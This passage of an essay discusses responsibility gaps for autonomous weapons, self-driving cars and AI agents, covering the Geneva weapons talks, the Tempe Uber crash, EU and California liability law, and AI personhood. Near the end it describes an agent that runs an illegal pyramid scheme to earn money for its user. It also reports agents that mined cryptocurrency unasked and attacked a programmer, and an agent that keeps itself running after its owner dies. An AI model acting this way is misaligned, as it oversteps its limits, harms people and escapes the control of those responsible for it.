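Sparrow's paper gives little support to this. None of its 53 endnotes cites Matthias. One cites an article of Sparrow's own that appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology* one issue after Matthias's, so he may have seen the earlier paper. But other endnotes show that he was already gathering material in 2002, with an email from the Future Combat Systems manager in April and visits to military web pages in August. He probably came to the problem independently.

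A link between the two papers had appeared in print by 2015. That year, in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller wrote that Sparrow's argument relies on what Matthias had called a responsibility gap, and that Sparrow's version is more specific because it depends on autonomy.

There is better evidence that Sparrow influenced campaigners than that Matthias did. Simpson and Müller report that Human Rights Watch credited Sparrow's argument in *Losing Humanity*, its 2012 report against "killer robots". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci only cite *Mind the Gap*, and the word "gap" in its title is weak evidence that Human Rights Watch took the idea from Matthias.

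### A tolerable rate of wrongful killing

Simpson and Müller reject Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. They agree that some killings leave nobody fully responsible. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger, and if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But Simpson and Müller hold Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his lieutenants responsible for the killings carried out by children whom the group abducted and armed in Uganda and neighbouring countries. More generally, they consider it negligent to give a child a weapon, just as it is negligent to let a learner drive off alone. So if a nearly autonomous weapon kills unjustly, they would usually blame the generals and politicians who sent it.

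This is a good answer to the surrender case if the army had reason to expect such killings. It is less convincing if the aircraft had behaved well for years, because then it is not obvious that anyone was negligent in trusting it.

For less autonomous weapons, whose aims the programmers have fixed, Simpson and Müller borrow the idea of a tolerance level from engineering. This is how reliable a system has to be, given what it costs and who bears the risk if it fails. Suppose the authorities approve a bridge for vehicles of up to 5 tons. If it collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible. But if it collapses in a flood expected only once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is responsible, because the money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere.

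Sometimes only a large number of cases can show whether a product is reliable enough. Suppose a malaria drug ought to cause hallucinations in no more than 1 in 1,000 patients. One patient's hallucinations do not show whether it meets that standard. The company may owe the patient compensation, but if the drug is good enough overall, nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller think the same could be true of a weapon that attacked, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants. For this to hold, the weapon must put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows.

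One objection is that such a weapon protects one country's soldiers by shifting the danger to another country's civilians. Simpson and Müller, partly following the philosopher James Lenman, respond by comparing ways of reducing a risk to 20 million people.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
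| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before in order to make everyone else safer. Under G everyone is safer, though some people gain more than others. Simpson and Müller argue that an autonomous weapon that meets their conditions is like G, since it removes the risk to the soldiers it replaces and lowers the risk to enemy civilians.

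That is right only if the same war would have happened anyway. A government that no longer has to risk its soldiers may start wars it would have avoided. Simpson and Müller call this objection serious and do not try to answer it. Experts also disagree about whether the weapons would be safer for civilians. Ronald Arkin expects they would be, and Noel Sharkey expects the opposite.

Sparrow would object even to a weapon with a very good record. Armies don't excuse a soldier for shooting prisoners just because his unit commits fewer crimes than most. A low rate of wrongful killing may be a good reason to use a weapon, but the relatives of the dead would still not know who was responsible. Simpson and Müller expect people to get used to robots, as they got used to artillery and supermarket self-checkouts, and to stop finding it disrespectful to be killed by one. Perhaps they will, but that would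 not settle who was responsible for the killing.

### The chain of command and the four gaps

Marcus Schulzke argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that if an autonomous weapon operates within the military hierarchy, its creators and its civilian and military superiors can share responsibility for what it does. He reasons that human soldiers do not act with complete autonomy either, because their superiors constrain what they may do and share responsibility for their actions. In the surrender case, those responsible could include the people who tested the aircraft, decided what it was allowed to attack, and sent it to a place where soldiers were likely to surrender. But each of them may have made only a small, excusable mistake, and it is not obvious that several such mistakes add up to a war crime.

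Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise both sides. They call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists", who treat the gap as new and intractable, and Simpson and Müller "deflationists", who play it down. They object that we know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas for AI this is exactly what lawyers are still arguing about. They also think the whole dispute has concentrated too much on blame, and they distinguish four gaps:

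- In a **culpability gap**, nobody is to blame for a wrong because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. This is the gap that Matthias described.
- In a **moral accountability gap**, people cannot explain their actions to one another because they do not understand the system they are using. A doctor may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
- In a **public accountability gap**, citizens cannot get an explanation from public agencies. Some private contractors that ran welfare systems for US states could not, or would not, say why those systems had failed.
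- In an **active responsibility gap**, people do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or they lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. Soldiers may know the law but have too little training with a new weapon to use it lawfully.

All four could arise from the bombing of the column, and they need different remedies. A public inquiry with access to the manufacturer's software might give the relatives an explanation even if no court could convict anybody. Better training wouldn't help the relatives, but it might prevent another such attack.

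Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to address the gaps together through meaningful human control, which requires people to keep enough control over an automated system to remain responsible for what it does. They want engineers and institutions to design the system, including the people and organisations around it, to fit the relevant human reasons and capacities. An aircraft that ignores a surrender does not meet this standard. The standard is useful for design because it applies before the aircraft flies, but it is less help to a court that must later decide which of the people who fell short of it should answer for the deaths.

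### What the Geneva drafts contain

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles under which humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine.

A group of government experts later began drafting possible elements of an agreement in a document known as the rolling text. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a version from November 2024 included a ban on using autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and duties on states to ensure human responsibility and accountability. The experts' December *Rolling Text* (2025) would have states refrain from acquiring autonomous weapons that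 they cannot use lawfully, except for a minimum number for training and countermeasures.

In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the text did not make clear that a lack of human control was a reason to prohibit a weapon. It also complained that the text no longer required a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable and explainable to the people responsible for using it. The dropped requirement is close to Matthias's point about foresight.

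By September 2026, the draft again included provisions on predictability and explainability. Human Rights Watch urged delegates to keep them in its statement to the *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Mexico's delegate welcomed them as a foundation for meaningful human control and accountability, according to an automatic United Nations transcript that is not an official record.

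The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) on EJIL: Talk!. Before the adoption, the chair explained that the report's working description was meant to cover a system that can itself pick out objects to attack within a category of targets, according to a United Nations transcript of the session. The description treats a specific group that military personnel have identified, such as a particular formation, differently. This distinction resembles Sparrow's between weapons that choose their targets and weapons that attack targets chosen for them. It also suggests a problem with his case, because the attack might fall outside the description if an officer had picked out the column before it surrendered and then sent the aircraft.

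Delegates also argued over the wording on human control. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye said that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, the September text would require much less than Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do.

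None of this shows that Matthias or Sparrow influenced the drafters. The law of war already places its duties on states and people, so a lawyer could conclude without reading any philosophy that accountability cannot pass to a machine. The 2019 principles also assume that people can remain responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Sparrow denies this, so the principles are closer to Schulzke's position.

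Campaigners are closer to Sparrow. The coalition Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), told the experts that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch had credited Sparrow in 2012, so his argument reached the campaign. Showing that it also shaped the draft would require evidence from the negotiations, such as a delegation that changed its position because of it.

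### The decision of November 2026

States disagree most about whether new rules should be binding. By September, more than 70 states supported the draft elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year earlier, 42 had signed a joint statement saying the same. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the experts' final report understated their progress but was good enough to start from.

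Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations at the convention's review conference in November. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough. Türkiye had joined the consensus in September but insisted that the experts' work should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

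On 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that one could also take a more pessimistic view. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding deal that year. Since the parties decide by consensus, any one of them can still block the text the experts produce.

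## Crashes, defective products and AI agents: who is liable

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the law often makes people pay for harm that was not their fault. This weakness in his argument matters more in civilian life than in war. Under strict liability, a person or firm must compensate the victim whether or not anyone was careless. In Britain, for example, someone who keeps a tiger has to pay for the injuries it causes, however good the cage was. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin (2020) argue against Matthias, in a footnote in *Philosophische Überlegungen zur Verantwortung von KI*, that someone can be legally responsible even if nobody made a mistake.

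Strict liability deals with the compensation part of Matthias's problem. It is also fairly easy to defend as just, because a manufacturer profits from its machines, can insure itself and can spread the cost among its buyers. Matthias himself accepts that insurance may cover a loss when a rover falls into a hole.

A firm can be made to pay under strict liability without being shown to have done anything wrong. Serious crimes usually require a guilty mind, such as an intention to cause harm or a conscious disregard of a risk. If an injured child's parents want someone to be blamed or punished, compensation from the manufacturer's insurer will not satisfy them.

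### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

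| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and assumes she is stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will continue along the next lane |
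| 1.5 | The software again finds an unknown object, now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The software finds a bicycle directly in the car's path and holds back emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had detected her early enough to stop, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross its path.

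People at Uber had made several choices that led to this. They had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the record of the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road. Uber had deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard to make the collision less severe.

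A rough calculation shows how much the last two choices mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, the maximum Uber allowed, it would have hit her at √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second, or about 18 mph. The actual speed would have been higher, because brakes take time to build up force and Uber limited how quickly they could do so.

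Uber also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

Vasquez was the remaining safeguard. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

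Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but Uber seldom checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in under a year. There is no evidence that anyone reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

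This is a poor example of Matthias's gap. Nothing in the investigation suggests that the car was changing its own rules as it drove, and the people behind it could have foreseen the danger. Uber trained its operators with dummies that stood in for jaywalking pedestrians, a hazard that it had left out of its software.

Vasquez had the last chance to prevent the crash, so she was not merely a scapegoat. But she had no say in how the software tracked pedestrians, whether Volvo's automatic braking stayed on, or whether she had a colleague beside her. Uber made those decisions long before the crash and without time pressure. Vasquez had the least control over the system, yet she was the only person convicted. Matthias worried about harms that nobody controls, but in Tempe many people each had some control.

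### The European Union's answer to machines that learn

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) comes much closer to Matthias's problem. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers liable without fault for damage caused by defective products, now expressly including software and AI systems. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must put it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

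The victim normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product. A recital, one of the numbered explanations before the binding articles, states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

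The directive rejects the reply that Matthias attributed to manufacturers, that a machine which changes its behaviour is only doing what it was built to do. Matthias also thought an operating manual could pass responsibility to the operator, but under the directive a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect, because a warning does not make a defective product safe.

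Ordinarily a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This would be a strong defence for the maker of a machine that keeps learning after sale, so the directive removes it where the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including machine-learning algorithms, according to the recitals. If continuous learning changes a product substantially, the law may treat it as a new product placed on the market at the time of the change.

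A court must presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The victim does not have to explain how the AI works, but the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

The directive still leaves the manufacturer one defence that resembles Matthias's argument. The manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available, but proving that it was itself unaware of the defect is not enough. If it can still update the product after selling it, it cannot rely only on what experts knew at the time of sale. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product, and some may keep older laws that already exclude it.

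How much the defence helps the maker of a learning machine may depend on how courts describe the defect. Suppose the robot dog's manufacturer proves that no expert could have predicted that the dog would learn to gallop. The manufacturer has a fairly good case if the defect was the gallop, but not if the defect was that the dog could learn to move fast near children, because any competent engineer could have discovered that. The recital on unexpected behaviour favours the second description, but recitals only guide how courts read the articles, and the article containing the defence makes no exception for learning machines.

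Of the victims in Matthias's four examples, only the injured child would have a straightforward claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, some damage to property, and the loss of private data. The executive who missed his meeting suffered a purely financial loss, which it excludes. It also excludes the loss of the Mars vehicle, because the vehicle is both the defective product itself and professional equipment. A healthy patient wrongly told that she has cancer would have to show that she suffered a medically recognised psychological injury and that the classifier was less safe than the public could expect.

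For most other claims, including those against operators such as clinics, victims depend on national law, which often requires proof of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make that proof easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

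### California's ban on blaming the machine

California took a narrower approach in AB 316, which came into force in January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 doesn't make anybody strictly liable. The victim still needs another legal ground, such as negligence, and the defendant can still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The law therefore blocks the crude version of Matthias's argument, that nobody else is responsible because the machine did it. His more careful version is still available, because a company can argue that it took reasonable care and could not have foreseen what its machine would do. In a negligence case, that argument may succeed.

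Neither the EU directive nor AB 316 mentions Matthias. Lawmakers could easily have reached both rules without him, since manufacturers had an obvious reason to blame the machine and courts had dealt with dangerous products long before AI. The laws show that the problem he described was real enough to need an answer, but not that he influenced them.

### Could the machine itself be liable?

Matthias later proposed a more radical answer. In his German book *Automaten als Träger von Rechten* ("Automata as Bearers of Rights"), he argued that legislators should make certain learning machines responsible under civil and even criminal law. A later book chapter likewise offers five criteria for purely legal responsibility.

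According to Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin, the book sets five conditions. The machine must have intentions, recognise and respond to reasons, and distinguish what it intends from what it merely foresees. It must also have second-order desires, which are desires about its own desires, like a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. Finally, it must be legally sane, meaning that its second-order desires resemble those of others around it.

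Matthias thinks a chess program already meets these conditions within the limited domain of chess. He follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we may treat something as having beliefs and goals if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Most people can only make sense of a chess program's moves by supposing that it wants to protect its king.

Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin reply that a useful way of talking does not show that the program really has intentions. People also say that a thermostat "notices" that a room is too warm. People can understand a chess computer perfectly well as a system that selects moves to reach a goal its makers gave it. Matthias admits that a machine's intentions come from its makers, but answers that human intentions similarly come from evolution. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin do not think this makes the two cases alike. They hold that responsibility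 requires reason, freedom and autonomy, and that AI systems will not have these in the foreseeable future.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine a related idea, that the most sophisticated autonomous robots should become "electronic persons" responsible for compensating the damage they cause. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users would pay into a fund for the victims. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin discuss this proposal alongside Matthias's gap, but they do not show that Parliament drew on his work. But in a 2020 resolution on AI liability, Parliament stated that AI systems did not need legal personality.

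The objection about reason and freedom is stronger against moral responsibility than against legal personhood, since companies don't have minds either and courts regularly fine them. A simpler objection is that creating an electronic person would add very little. If manufacturers and owners provide all the money anyway, legislators can make them directly liable and require them to buy insurance.

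Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe a case in which that would not be enough. An AI agent earns money to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. If it was built from open-source code written by volunteers around the world, the victim may have nobody to sue.

Leibo and colleagues compare an AI agent with a ship. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim, which is useful when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. The law does not require the ship to be conscious. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat personhood as a set of rights and duties that lawmakers can assign separately. People could sue an AI agent, and a court could seize its money or stop its software, without the agent getting a vote or any other human right.

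This proposal is more modest and more convincing than holding a chess program criminally responsible. But a ship is valuable and hard to copy, whereas an agent might have only a few dollars in its account when a court acts against it, and a copy might be running elsewhere. Companies might also use such agents as they now use shell companies, leaving victims to sue a defendant with no money. Personhood for ownerless agents would need a rule that the people behind an agent remain liable if they can be found.

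### Crimes committed through AI agents

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies Matthias's idea to AI agents, which pursue goals with little supervision. He credits Matthias with the term "responsibility gap" and cites the 2004 paper for the claim that developers cannot be responsible for behaviour they could not foresee. Matthias's argument concerns machines that learn in use, but Krook's agents may be unpredictable without such learning, because of a vague instruction, an error, or an attacker who slips them new instructions. Krook also cites Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, without mentioning that they deny that responsibility gaps exist.

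In his main example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people through an online job platform to register a company and run meetings. The user never intended a crime and is shocked to discover the scheme.

Krook, who works mainly with English law, considers each possible culprit. The user and the developer had no criminal intent. The agent is not a legal person and cannot have a guilty mind in the legal sense. The hired workers are guilty only if they knew enough about what they were doing, and the agent may have split the scheme into tasks that each look harmless.

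English law has long held that when a criminal uses people who do not know what they are doing, the person who planned the crime is responsible, not the innocent helpers. In one case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave it to their child without knowing it was poisoned. The child died, and the court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife. In the pyramid scheme, however, the planner is a piece of software, which no court can convict.

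Krook sets out five scenarios and considers the liability of four parties in each: the user, the agent, the developer and the hired worker. Of the 20 results, he finds clear liability in one, liability that depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and no liability in nine. The count of nine makes the gap look larger than it is, because five of those results are the agent, counted once in each scenario. Another is a user who may be guilty but whom the police cannot identify, which is a problem of detection.

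The pyramid scheme remains the strongest case, but even there Krook dismisses the developer's liability rather quickly. Negligence depends on what a developer should have foreseen as well as what it did foresee, and he later accepts that internal tests or earlier incidents could show that a danger was known. In his own examples, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba mined cryptocurrency during its training without being asked, and another agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. As such reports accumulate, it gets harder for a developer to claim surprise. But in ordinary criminal law, carelessness is usually not enough for a fraud conviction, so a developer could be negligent and still not be guilty of running the scheme.

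Krook would extend criminal liability. He proposes strict liability for users and hired workers where the risks are common knowledge, and for developers whose agents endanger society as a whole. He would also make it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards. Australian courts offer another model, in which a judge can infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies. That model would have been a promising way to examine Uber's decisions before the Tempe crash.

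Strict criminal liability would give courts someone to convict, but it would create the injustice Matthias wanted to avoid. It may be fair to fine a large company for a risk it chose to run, but it is much harder to justify convicting a worker who accepted an ordinary job online without knowing it was part of a fraud. Krook also rejects punishing the agent, because its user could open a new session and repeat the crime, and banning the whole model would affect every customer who had done nothing wrong.

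The people who lost money in the pyramid scheme might not get much help from the new civil laws either. Their loss is purely financial, so the European Union's directive does not cover it. In California, the user and the developer could not argue in their defense that the agent had acted on its own, but the victims would still need a legal ground for their claim. If they sued for negligence, both defendants could argue that they had taken reasonable care and that nobody could have foreseen the scheme.
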